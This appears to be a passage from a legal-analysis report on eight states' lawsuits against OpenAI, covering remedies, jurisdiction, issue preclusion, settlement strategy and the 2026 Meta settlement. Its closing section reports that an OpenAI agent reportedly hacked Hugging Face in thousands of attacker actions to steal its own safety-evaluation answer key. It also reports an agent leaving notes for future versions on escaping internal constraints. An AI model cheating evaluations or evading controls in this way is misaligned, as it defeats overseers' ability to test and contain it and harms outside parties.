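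Torrez had wanted more, including stronger age verification and changes to the systems that recommend content. Biedscheid declined to make Meta change its algorithms because he thought such an order could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also let Meta keep end-to-end encryption. Meta said it would appeal, so the money and the new rules may both change.

The eight states have an advantage over Torrez on this point, because Section 230 applies poorly to answers that ChatGPT writes itself. But *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will argue those answers are speech under the First Amendment. A judge who agreed even partly might be as reluctant to order changes to ChatGPT's behavior as Biedscheid was to order a redesign of Instagram.

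Zweifel-Keegan notes that their shared evidence is still limited. Torrez had his undercover investigation and more than two years to obtain Meta's records before trial.

### The orders the states want

Some of the orders the states want are normal for a consumer protection case. They want OpenAI to stop misleading people and to change how ChatGPT works for young users. OpenAI has already made some changes for young users with ChatGPT for Teens, so the argument over that part will probably be about whether the safeguards are good enough.

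The states also want OpenAI to delete data. How burdensome such an order would be depends on what it covers. Deleting the chat logs of Montana teenagers would be fairly easy. But if OpenAI also trained its models on those conversations, the state could argue that the company still benefits from illegally collected data through the models. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy children's data and the algorithms it had built with that data. Removing the data of one state's children from a finished model is harder than deleting their accounts, and retraining a large model is expensive.

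OpenAI would also have to delay any deletion, because it can't destroy chat logs that either side needs as evidence. The August letter from Bird's coalition asked the company to preserve all data that might be relevant, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs for another lawsuit, over the company's objections about users' privacy, according to Privado.

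The most ambitious requests concern the development of new models. Griffin wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm its safeguards work, according to Stan. He also wants it to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows they will act in line with human values.

It is less clear which other states want this. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes a Reuters report that the states as a group are asking courts to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are "aligned with human values." Zweifel-Keegan likewise describes the whole group as asking for a halt to testing and the deletion of data. The complaints share long passages, so several may well contain the same requests. But Arkansas is the only one of the eight that press coverage names individually as asking for either limit on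 model development.

Four of the eight attorneys general had made a milder version of the testing request in August. In a letter, Iowa Attorney General Bird's coalition, which included Arkansas, Idaho and Kansas, asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack until it could run them in "a controlled and responsible way," according to her office. A court order with the same wording would bind OpenAI, unlike the letter.

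A judge could issue such an order only if the violation justified it. If OpenAI broke the law only by exaggerating its safety testing, the natural remedy is an order to stop exaggerating, and banning a whole line of research would go far beyond that. An order about testing would be much easier to justify if a state proves a claim about OpenAI's conduct, such as Griffin's claim that it ran its tests carelessly enough to endanger the public or Bird's count on the testing of agents.

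The states also have to show that the danger continues, and OpenAI will point to anything it has changed since July. The August letter said that OpenAI's products might pose an imminent risk of "substantial and irreparable harm," and Idaho's complaint says that the public has already suffered irreparable harm, Fortune reports. Judges traditionally look for irreparable harm when they consider an injunction, because harm that money can repair usually doesn't justify one.

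The request about self-improving models is also too vague. For example, it is unclear whether a model improves itself when it writes part of the software OpenAI uses to train the next model. There is also no agreed test for alignment with human values, or agreement on whose values count. A court order has to be clear enough for the company to know when it is disobeying. Griffin's request for outside monitors is easier to turn into an order, because a judge can appoint monitors and give them a list of safeguards to check.

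### Whether one state can restrict work done in another

OpenAI does much of its research in San Francisco. If a judge in Conway, Arkansas, ordered the company to stop testing its advanced models, the order would affect every state where people use them. OpenAI would argue that Arkansas has no authority to decide this for other states.

A court with jurisdiction over a defendant can order it to act outside the state. Whether Arkansas law can govern research in California is a harder question. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), have shaped most of the argument about it.

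The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read that as a limit on what states can do on their own. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required beer companies to promise that their prices in the state were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. The law effectively controlled what the companies could charge in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. *Healy* seemed to mean that a state law was invalid if its practical effect was to control business entirely outside the state. On that reading, the Arkansas request would probably fail.

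*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made that reading much harder to defend. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers said they would have to change how they raised pigs nationwide. All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere. They read *Healy* as a case about a law that protected local buyers at other states' expense.

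The attorneys general can argue that they are in the same position as California in the pork case, because their consumer laws treat an Arkansas company and a San Francisco company alike. OpenAI may reply that it trains one model for everybody and can't build a separate version for Arkansas, but the pork producers made a similar complaint about the cost of separating pigs and still lost.

But California regulated pork sold in California, so a farmer in Iowa could keep using small pens and sell the meat elsewhere. Griffin's request, as Stan describes it, would stop the tests themselves, even if OpenAI never offered the resulting model to anyone in Arkansas. In *Ross* the Court left room to strike down laws that directly regulate transactions in other states by people with no connection to the regulating state. OpenAI has a connection to Arkansas because it does business there, but *Ross* doesn't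 settle whether that lets Arkansas regulate OpenAI's work in California.

OpenAI can also rely on *BMW v. Gore* (1996). BMW had repainted a damaged new car and sold it to an Alabama man without telling him. An Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his $4,000 loss by the roughly 1,000 similar cars BMW had sold nationwide. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW to change conduct that was lawful in other states. The Court treated a jury's award as an exercise of state power, like a statute, and the same reasoning should apply to a judge's injunction. The case also limits penalties, so Arkansas can penalize OpenAI for misleading Arkansans but not Texans.

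The states would answer that they want to prevent harm at home. An agent that escapes from a test in San Francisco can attack a hospital's computers in Little Rock. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court said that a state could punish someone for acts outside its borders if that person intended to cause harm within the state and did. But OpenAI didn't intend the July attack, and the victim the states name was not an Arkansas consumer. Griffin would be asking the court to stop lawful research because of a risk that everyone in the country shares, and the other 49 states could claim the same right to decide how to handle that risk.

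Iowa may have a more ordinary argument, because OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model in 2023, on Microsoft computers near Des Moines. If OpenAI still trains or tests models there, Bird can argue that Iowa can regulate that work like any other business in the state. She would need evidence of where the tests run, which OpenAI has little reason to volunteer.

California Attorney General Bonta has the easiest case on this issue because California can regulate research that takes place in the state. In his complaint, he accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards while it experiments with its models, and he is asking a San Francisco court for an injunction. If he wins, the other states would get much of the protection they want without having to prove that their own laws apply to research in California.

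OpenAI may also argue that a national problem calls for a national regulator. On the day the eight states sued, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent demands for documents about security incidents and safeguards to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, according to Zweifel-Keegan. But an investigation doesn't override state law, and Congress has passed no law that clearly does.

An outright halt to testing looks hard to defend in any of the eight states, and a ban on self-improving models looks even harder. A judge could avoid most of the difficulty by writing an order closer to the California pork law. Under such an order, OpenAI could still develop any model it liked in San Francisco, but it could not offer a new one to people in Arkansas until outside monitors had checked its safeguards. OpenAI might find it simpler to meet that condition than to leave the state.

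A broader order would also be awkward to enforce. Iowa's statute sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for each day that a company intentionally violates an injunction, or about $1.8 million a year, which OpenAI could easily afford. Kansas allows up to $20,000 per violation of an order and Arizona up to $25,000, so courts there would again have to decide how to count violations. A judge can also hold a company in contempt and impose larger fines until it obeys, which would probably worry OpenAI more than the statutory penalties.

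## How one suit affects the others, and how they might settle

If Bird wins in Des Moines, other attorneys general may be able to stop OpenAI from disputing facts she proved there, but OpenAI normally can't use a loss by her against them. A joint action would have removed this advantage, because a single judgment would have bound all eight states, win or lose. How much the advantage helps them depends on which state wins first, and none of the eight attorneys general has cited it in press coverage as a reason for filing separately.

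### Which rulings carry over

The rule of issue preclusion can stop a party that lost a point in one case from contesting it again in another. It applies only if the first court actually decided the point, the judgment depended on it, and the losing party had a fair chance to argue it. Someone who took no part in the first case had no such chance, so the ruling normally can't bind them.

The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008). Greg Herrick had asked the Federal Aviation Administration for documents about a 1930s plane, sued when it refused, and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then sued for the same documents with the same lawyer. The lower courts dismissed Taylor's case, reasoning that Herrick had in effect represented him. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The case concerned claim preclusion, a related rule that blocks whole lawsuits, but the reasoning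 also applies to single issues.

If Labrador lost in Boise, Hilgers could still try to prove the same allegations in Nebraska. The two states share counsel, but so did Taylor and Herrick, and the Court did not think that was enough to bind Taylor to Herrick's loss.

As an exception, someone who controls another party's lawsuit can be bound by the result. In *Montana v. United States* (1979), the federal government had told a contractor to challenge a Montana tax in the state's courts, paid its lawyers and directed its appeal. After the contractor lost, the Supreme Court would not let the government bring the same challenge in its own name. OpenAI could try a similar argument if it found that one state's lawyers were running all eight cases. Ordinary cooperation shouldn't be enough, since each attorney general still controls their own case, but the argument would be stronger the more the states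 acted like a single plaintiff.

OpenAI is in a worse position because it is the defendant in every case. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission had already persuaded a judge that Parklane had misled its shareholders. Shareholders who had taken no part in that case asked the court, in their own suit, to treat the point as settled. The Supreme Court allowed it because Parklane had already had a full chance to defend itself, even though this meant Parklane lost its right to have a jury decide the point.

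If Bird wins before a judge, the ruling could likewise settle a fact that a jury would otherwise have decided in Arkansas. The Arkansas courts would first have to decide whether the state's own jury guarantee allows that.

The Court also gave trial judges reasons to refuse. It may be unfair to let a newcomer rely on an earlier ruling if:

- the newcomer could easily have joined the first case but waited to see who won
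- the defendant had little at stake in the first case, or couldn't foresee the later ones
- other courts had decided the same point in the defendant's favor
- the second case gives the defendant important procedural rights that it lacked in the first

OpenAI would have trouble with the second of these, since it knows about all eight cases and has every reason to defend the first one hard. It could argue that the states avoided a joint action to exploit any early win. The states could reasonably answer that no court could easily have heard all their claims together and that they all sued on the same day.

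Inconsistent rulings would help OpenAI most. *Parklane* cites law professor Brainerd Currie's example of a train crash that injures 50 passengers, each of whom sues the railroad. The railroad wins the first 25 cases and loses the 26th. It would be absurd to let the other 24 passengers collect automatically because of that one loss. If OpenAI had already won in Idaho and Montana, a judge in West Virginia would have good reason not to treat a later loss in Iowa as binding.

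#### Where OpenAI loses first

*Parklane* sets the rule for federal courts, and each state has its own version. Under federal law, a court in one state generally has to give another state's judgment the same effect it would have in the state that issued it. The law of the state where OpenAI loses first therefore matters most.

Iowa and West Virginia let a plaintiff who wasn't in an earlier case rely on a ruling against the defendant in that case, with safeguards much like those in *Parklane*. Iowa's Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Hunter v. City of Des Moines* (1981), and West Virginia's did so in *Conley v. Spillers* (1983). Courts in Idaho, Montana and Nebraska usually ask whether the party facing the earlier ruling took part in the first case, but don't require this of the party relying on it, so a new plaintiff may be able to use the ruling there too. Arkansas courts have been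 more cautious.

Rulings in Arizona and Kansas are the least helpful to other states. Arizona courts generally let a party that wasn't in an earlier case use the ruling as a defense, but not to win a claim. Kansas still requires both sides to have taken part in the first case. If Mayes or Kobach wins, OpenAI might therefore be free to contest everything again elsewhere, whereas other states could use a win by Bird or McCuskey against it.

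Even then, only some of a judgment would carry over. The statutes differ, so a finding that OpenAI broke Iowa law wouldn't prove that it broke Idaho's, and a finding that it misled people wouldn't prove the willfulness that Arizona requires for penalties. A finding of fact would be more useful to other states. If a judge in Des Moines found that OpenAI had released a model without running tests it told the public it had run, other states could try to hold the company to that finding.

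A judge who decides a case alone usually explains which facts the state proved. A jury may answer only a few questions, and if its verdict doesn't show which of several safety claims it found false, another state may have nothing definite to use. Bird probably won't get a jury on her main claim, which would make any findings in her favor easier for other states to use.

Private plaintiffs could also try to use a state's win in their own cases. OpenAI faces around 80 injury and state suits, so it risks more in the first trial than the money that one state can collect.

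### Eight chances instead of one

Separate suits also change the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the states' case has a 30% chance of success whether they sue jointly or separately. In a joint action with one verdict, there is a 30% chance that all eight states win and a 70% chance that none does.

Now suppose they file eight suits, each with a 30% chance, and that the result of one has nothing to do with the results of the others. The chance that all eight lose is 0.7 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 6%. So the chance that at least one wins is:

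1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%

A joint action with a 30% chance of winning for all eight states and eight separate suits with a 30% chance each would both produce 2.4 wins on average. Filing separately makes a total defeat much less likely, but it also makes winning all eight almost impossible, at about one in 15,000.

An attorney general who cares only about their own state gains nothing from this, since Montana's chance is 30% in both versions. The states benefit as a group, because one win may give the others facts they can use and would put pressure on OpenAI to settle with everyone.

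The eight suits are closely linked because the states rely on much the same evidence. If OpenAI's internal records turn out to be harmless, all eight cases get weaker.

A slightly more realistic example accounts for this. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the records are damaging. If they are, each state has a 60% chance of winning, and if not, each has only a 10% chance. Each state's overall chance is still 30% (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1), but the chance that at least one state wins falls from 94% to 74%.

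| How the states sue | At least one win | All eight lose | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint action | 30% | 70% | 2.4 |
| Eight independent suits | 94% | 6% | 2.4 |
| Eight suits that depend on the same records | 74% | 26% | 2.4 |

If the records decided everything, the states would win all eight suits or lose them all, with the same odds as in the joint action. Different judges, juries and statutes make the outcomes partly independent, so filing eight suits is better than having one chance to win, but much worse than having eight independent chances.

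Issue preclusion could raise the expected number of wins as well as spread the risk. If the eight independent suits went to trial one after another, and every later court treated the first win as deciding its own case, the states could expect about 5.8 wins instead of 2.4. No court would go that far, because each state has some points of its own to prove. But the potential gain helps explain why judges are wary of letting plaintiffs try their cases one after another.

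### Sharing documents and testimony

The states can reduce the cost of separate suits by gathering evidence once. Their lawyers can exchange drafts, research and notes on witnesses under a common-interest agreement, which helps keep the material confidential from OpenAI even after they share it.

OpenAI's own records are harder to share. A company usually hands over sensitive documents under a protective order, in which the judge limits who can see them. Unless the order allows it, Kobach's office can't send OpenAI's test results to Labrador's. Each state can ask its judge to add a clause letting it share the documents with the other seven, or OpenAI may agree to give all eight states the same set.

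Courts have reason to let the states share documents they obtain from OpenAI. In *Garcia v. Peeples* (1987), a case about a car fire, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that a judge had gone too far in stopping a plaintiff from sharing General Motors' documents with people bringing similar suits. The court thought sharing would save effort and make it harder for a company to give different answers in different courts. The decision doesn't bind courts in any of the eight states, but the same question will come up in all of them.

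Testimony from one suit can also be used in another. In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before trial. The states can schedule one deposition for several cases, so that Altman, for instance, testifies for all of them in one sitting. If they don't, a court may still accept the transcript from an earlier case, especially if OpenAI's lawyers had the opportunity and a similar reason to question the witness then. Executives' statements about their work generally count as the company's own, which makes them easier to use against it.

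Many of the insiders probably live in California, and a Nebraska judge can't make them come to a trial in Buffalo County. But nearly every state has adopted a uniform law that helps lawyers get testimony from witnesses in other states. Hilgers's lawyers can send a Nebraska subpoena to a California court clerk, who issues a local version. The witness then has to answer questions near home in a recorded deposition, which the lawyers can play at trial.

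OpenAI also learns from every case. After the first trial, its lawyers will know which witnesses were convincing and what the states' experts say under cross-examination. The states can adjust too, but they have committed to much the same account in all eight complaints.

### The costs of separate cases

OpenAI can ask each of the eight judges to dismiss the suit, and each state would then have to reply under its own statutes. Sharing drafts makes each reply cheaper than writing it from scratch. Judges can refuse to let the states question the same executive repeatedly, so a state that skips a joint deposition might not get to question that executive later. How much taxpayers pay depends partly on the states' arrangements with outside law firms.

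The more serious danger is an early loss. Under *Taylor*, a judgment against Idaho wouldn't bind Kansas, and an Idaho ruling doesn't bind a Kansas judge. But lawyers routinely send judges new decisions from other courts, and the Kansas judge could find the Idaho court's reasoning persuasive. If the Idaho judge threw out an allegation that appears almost word for word in the Kansas complaint, OpenAI would not need to explain why the ruling was relevant.

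If one state wins first, issue preclusion can bind OpenAI to a few factual findings in the other suits. That advantage is weaker because, if the first state loses, judges in the other seven can follow the ruling's legal reasoning. The loss may matter more if it comes early, since judges rule on motions to dismiss long before any state has proved a fact.

#### Conflicting rulings

Courts have already disagreed about nearly identical claims against Meta. In October 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland ruled that Section 230 blocked parts of the states' case over Instagram's design, including claims about endless feeds. Within days, a Massachusetts state judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense and let that state's Instagram suit go ahead.

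The courts could disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT says. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot company for her teenage son's death, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that those words were speech. Another judge could easily decide that ChatGPT's words are speech, because people use it to receive information and ideas.

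If eight courts split on a federal question like this, the US Supreme Court can settle it, but only if it agrees to take a case, and perhaps years later. If courts in Arizona and Idaho disagree about whether a practice is "unfair" under state law, nobody can settle the disagreement, because each court is interpreting its own state's law and both can be right.

Conflicting injunctions would cause more practical trouble. Suppose a judge in Arkansas ordered OpenAI to check users' ages with identity documents, while a judge in Montana ordered it to collect less data from minors. OpenAI could probably run a different sign-up process in each state, but incompatible orders about how to test the same model would be harder to follow. In many cases it could obey the strictest order everywhere, which would give one judge great influence over a national product.

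The states can prevent some of these conflicts by asking every court for the same wording, but they can't make the judges agree to it. A settlement is the most reliable way to get one set of rules from eight lawsuits.

### The Meta settlement of August 2026

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. They were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026). Meta settled on August 26, in the trial's second week, without admitting wrongdoing. Kerr County Lead reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the two sides told the judge that they had been in talks for more than two years.

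The Meta settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists all eight states now suing OpenAI among the participants.

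States that sued Meta in their own courts could still join the common settlement, as Arkansas and Iowa did. Tennessee also had its own case, and the settlement halted a trial there, according to IAPP.

Florida, New Mexico and Texas were the only states that did not join Meta's multistate settlement. Texas made its own deal, and New Mexico already had its $942 million award. Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*).

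#### Why the totals differ

Reports give the size of the settlement as $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion, depending on what they count.

The smallest figure, $16.68 billion, is the maximum for the lawsuit that was on trial, according to court papers cited in *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta also agreed to pay $459 million for other privacy claims, bringing the total to about $17.1 billion, plus $75 million in legal fees, according to *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The separate Texas deal, worth about $1 billion, brings the total to roughly $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

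All of these figures are maximums, and Meta is guaranteed to pay only about 70% of the money. Meta puts the guaranteed part at $12.7 billion out of $18 billion. Fortune (2026) found that the District of Columbia's attorney general put it at $12.1 billion and Connecticut's at $12.19 billion. Most of the gap is probably because Meta's total includes Texas and the other two apparently don't.

Meta will pay in annual installments over ten years, so the money is also worth less than the stated total. The company expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement, well below even the guaranteed amount, most likely because the payments are spread over so long.

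California will get between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, or about $38 to $53 per resident. Alabama announced $117.3 million, or about $23 per resident. Part of the difference may be because California helped lead the lawsuit and Alabama was not a plaintiff. However, two states are too few to work out the formula for dividing the money.

#### The part that depends on rivals

Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion or so only if its competitors accept similar terms. For that to happen, according to Meta, YouTube and TikTok have to introduce a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, a night mode and age checks. Each also has to pay the states an amount matching Meta's conditional share, half of which depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) adds that Snap has to adopt the safety measures too, but that only the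 larger platforms have to pay.

According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the competitors can meet the safety condition by settling with the states, becoming subject to a law that imposes equivalent rules, or complying voluntarily in a way that someone can verify. The arrangement can also collapse if a big new competitor appears. An app counts as one if it works like the existing apps and, for four months in a row, has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it.

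The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. So does Meta, which within hours urged YouTube and TikTok to sign up. Calvert notes that critics call this "regulatory capture via litigation," meaning a company uses a settlement to shape the rules for its whole industry.

Two other clauses deal with states that hold out for more. If Meta accepts stricter terms with any one state, every participating state gets them within 30 days. If a state settles comparable claims with another social media company on easier terms, Meta gets those terms from that state.

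#### What Meta has to change

By default, teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. If the rivals join, the limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta also has to hide the number of likes and offer teenagers a feed that doesn't use their personal data. An independent auditor will check compliance and report to a committee of attorneys general from both parties. JURIST reports that the courts can enforce the terms, most of which last ten years.

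A judge might have refused to order some of these changes. Calvert reports that critics say several of them would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. In New Mexico, the judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms partly for that reason. A company can agree to limits that a court would hesitate to impose, which matters for the OpenAI suits because their most ambitious requests look hard to win at trial.

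### Whether states get more by settling separately

Texas is the usual example of a state that does well by suing alone. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition, which Paxton called the largest settlement any single state had won (Lathan, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion*). Texas reached that deal about two years after suing (Legal Newsline, 2024). In 2025 it got $1.375 billion from Google over location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. By contrast, the 40 states in Google's 2022 location settlement shared $391.5 million.

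Arizona is a closer comparison than Texas. It sued Google over location tracking in its own courts in 2020 and settled for $85 million in October 2022, about six weeks before the 40 states did.

The amounts per resident below are rough and use census estimates from around the time of each deal.

| Settlement | Who settled | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, location tracking (2022) | 40 states | $391.5 million | Under $2 |
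| Google, location tracking (2022) | Arizona | $85 million | About $12 |
| Meta, facial recognition (2024) | Texas | $1.4 billion | About $45 |
| Google, location, browsing and biometric data (2025) | Texas | $1.375 billion | About $43 |
| Meta, young users (2026) | 47 states, D.C. and three territories | $12.1 billion guaranteed, up to $17.1 billion | About $42, up to $59 |
| Meta, young users (2026) | Texas | About $1 billion | About $32 |

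In 2022, Google settled separately with Arizona and with a group of 40 states over much the same location-tracking conduct, and Arizona got about seven times as much per resident. But Arizona had spent more than two years in court, while the 40 states were settling an investigation, so Arizona may have got more simply because it had sued.

The 2026 Meta deals suggest the opposite. The group, which had taken its case to trial, got more per resident than Texas did, even without the money that depends on rivals. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Paxton announced his deal on the same day as the group's, and its terms include a similar two-hour daily limit. The largest per-resident sum in the table went to a joint action, although New Mexico's award of more than $440 per resident would be far larger if it survives Meta's appeal.

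These figures can't show what any state would have received if it had sued differently. The Texas biometric law allows up to $25,000 per violation, far more than most consumer protection statutes, and the 2024 case was about a feature that had scanned faces in photographs for more than a decade. States also tend to sue alone when they have an unusually strong case or a useful statute. The table leaves out legal fees, payment delays and the value of the changes each company agreed to make.

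OpenAI also can't absorb a settlement the size of Meta's as easily as Meta can. Meta's settlement is more than 12 times larger than the next-largest big technology privacy settlement of the past four years, but it is only 1.17% of Meta's market value (Hong, 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*).

### How the OpenAI cases might settle

OpenAI has a strong reason to settle before any state wins a judgment. A settlement ordinarily has no effect under issue preclusion, because no court has decided the disputed facts, as the Supreme Court noted in *Arizona v. California* (2000). If Bird were about to win in Iowa, OpenAI might pay her more than her case alone was worth to keep the Iowa court's findings out of the other cases. The maximum penalties in Iowa could be quite small, so OpenAI's wish to avoid those findings may be her strongest leverage.

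OpenAI could try to settle with the eight states one at a time, starting with whichever would accept the least. The states can protect themselves with a clause like Meta's, under which a state that settles early gets any stricter safety terms that a later state wins. This makes settling early safer for the states but gives OpenAI a reason to resist every later demand, since each concession would also apply to every state that had already settled.

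A single large settlement seems more likely in the end, because it would give OpenAI one set of rules. OpenAI could negotiate with the 42 states already investigating it as a group. The eight could keep control of their lawsuits until then and join that settlement, much as Arkansas and Iowa did with Meta. Other attorneys general who sued OpenAI on their own might prefer separate deals. Uthmeier and Paxton both stayed out of the Meta group.

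OpenAI may also want terms that bind its competitors. Because it has complained about being singled out, it might favor a payment that depends on Google and Anthropic accepting the same limits. But the chatbot market changes faster than social media, so the states would have trouble deciding which competitors had to join, and new companies might keep disrupting the agreement. Ten-year rules written for today's chatbots could also quickly go out of date.

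A settlement with the states probably wouldn't end the private suits. The Meta agreement doesn't affect claims by individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to "stop the bleeding" from its other lawsuits would not work. OpenAI would have to keep enough money for families with their own claims.

Doubts about OpenAI's finances could start a race among the plaintiffs to settle. Some analysts expect the company to face a funding crisis by 2027 even without counting its legal liabilities, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the states could generally continue their lawsuits and seek court orders, because federal bankruptcy law makes an exception for governments enforcing their laws. But they would have to wait with other creditors for any money. An attorney general who doubted that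 OpenAI could pay everyone would have a reason to settle early, even for less.

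## How bipartisan the coalition is

Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and Kris Mayes of Arizona is the only Democrat. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls the suits part of a "coordinated bipartisan legal effort." Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird spoke at the Iowa Capitol of the "power in this bipartisan group." *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* instead describes "a notable partisan cast."

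Both descriptions are fair, because "bipartisan" has several meanings. It can mean only that a group has at least one member from each party, that the two parties have roughly equal numbers, or that members of both parties want the same thing, which in a lawsuit means bringing the same claims and asking for the same remedies.

The coalition is bipartisan only because of Mayes, a Democrat. All the other attorneys general in it are Republicans.

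The coalition is far from balanced, with seven Republican attorneys general and one Democrat, Kris Mayes of Arizona. When the eight sued, Republicans held the attorney general's office in 27 states and Democrats held it in 23. Eight states picked at random would include at most one Democrat only about 4% of the time. The group is less lopsided by population, since Arizona has almost a third of the people in the eight states. If courts count violations by user, Mayes's case could be one of the most expensive for OpenAI.

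### Whether Arizona's case differs from the Republicans'

The best way to test whether the two parties agree is to compare Mayes's case with those of Republicans such as Bird and Hilgers.

Mayes's and Hilgers's announcements have nearly the same title, and both begin by accusing OpenAI of hurting people. Uthmeier, a Republican like Hilgers, sued before the coalition did, and his announcement is different. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and aggressively marketing ChatGPT to children. The wording therefore seems to depend more on who was in the coalition than on party.

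The complaints also cover much the same harms. According to Levy and Zweifel-Keegan, Bird and Mayes both sue over ChatGPT's medical advice, its imitation of compassion, and OpenAI's testing of agents. Bird gives more attention to older users, while Mayes stresses that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it. Neither concern is obviously partisan.

The differences between the eight complaints don't follow party lines. Arkansas's stands out because Griffin, a Republican, adds several claims that don't depend on deception. Mayes, a Democrat, relies on a single consumer protection statute, as Republicans Kobach and Labrador appear to do, so her case is closer to theirs than Griffin's is.

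Whether the states agree on remedies is less clear. Xinhua attributes the proposed limits on self-improving models only to "some of the legal demands." Press coverage doesn't individually name Mayes, Bird or Hilgers as asking for those limits.

The coalition is therefore bipartisan in that members of both parties make largely the same accusations. This would be more impressive if Mayes and the Republicans had reached the same position independently, without shared drafting. Still, Mayes chose to make the accusations in an Arizona court under her own name, and she will have to defend them there.

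### The party make-up of earlier groups

The table counts attorneys general by their party at the time, including appointed ones and the District of Columbia's.

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Suits against Meta, October 2023 | 20 | 22 |
| Suits against TikTok, October 2024 | 4 | 10 |
| Investigation of OpenAI, June 2026 | At least 13 | At least 10 |
| Iowa-led letter to OpenAI, August 2026 | 15 | 0 |
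| Suits against OpenAI, October 14, 2026 | 7 | 1 |

The Meta group was bipartisan by any of these standards. Four attorneys general from each party led the investigation that began in 2021, and most of the group then signed one federal complaint. The first states to go to trial were three with Democratic attorneys general and one, Kentucky, with a Republican.

Like the October 2026 coalition, the earlier TikTok group was uneven, with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But it would still have included both parties if any one member had left.

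OpenAI has not named the investigation's 42 members, but there are too many for all of them to come from one party. When the investigation began, 23 states and the District of Columbia had Democratic attorneys general. Even if all 24 had joined, along with all five territories, the group would have only 29 members, so at least 13 must be states with Republican attorneys general. The same calculation with the parties reversed gives at least ten Democrats. If all 42 members are states, the group includes at least 19 Republicans and 15 Democrats.

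Attorneys general often divide by party when they sue the federal government, but those from both parties usually join large consumer cases against companies. A consumer case with seven Republicans and one Democrat is therefore unusual.

### The Iowa-led inquiry of August 2026

On August 3, 2026, ten weeks before the eight states sued, Bird led a group of 15 Republican attorneys general in writing to Sam Altman with questions about the Hugging Face hack. State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency* describes the group as "15 Republican AGs." Besides Bird, five of them later sued OpenAI, those from Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska. The other nine represented Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah.

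Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office published, relies on press reports and Hugging Face's interim findings. According to the letter, the agent carried out more than 17,000 "attacker actions" while trying to steal the answer key to its own safety evaluation. OpenAI worked out that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys general also pointed to earlier warning signs, including an agent that reportedly left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

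They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of any earlier intrusions or concerns about testing safeguards. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which could help the states, whose complaints now rely partly on insiders.

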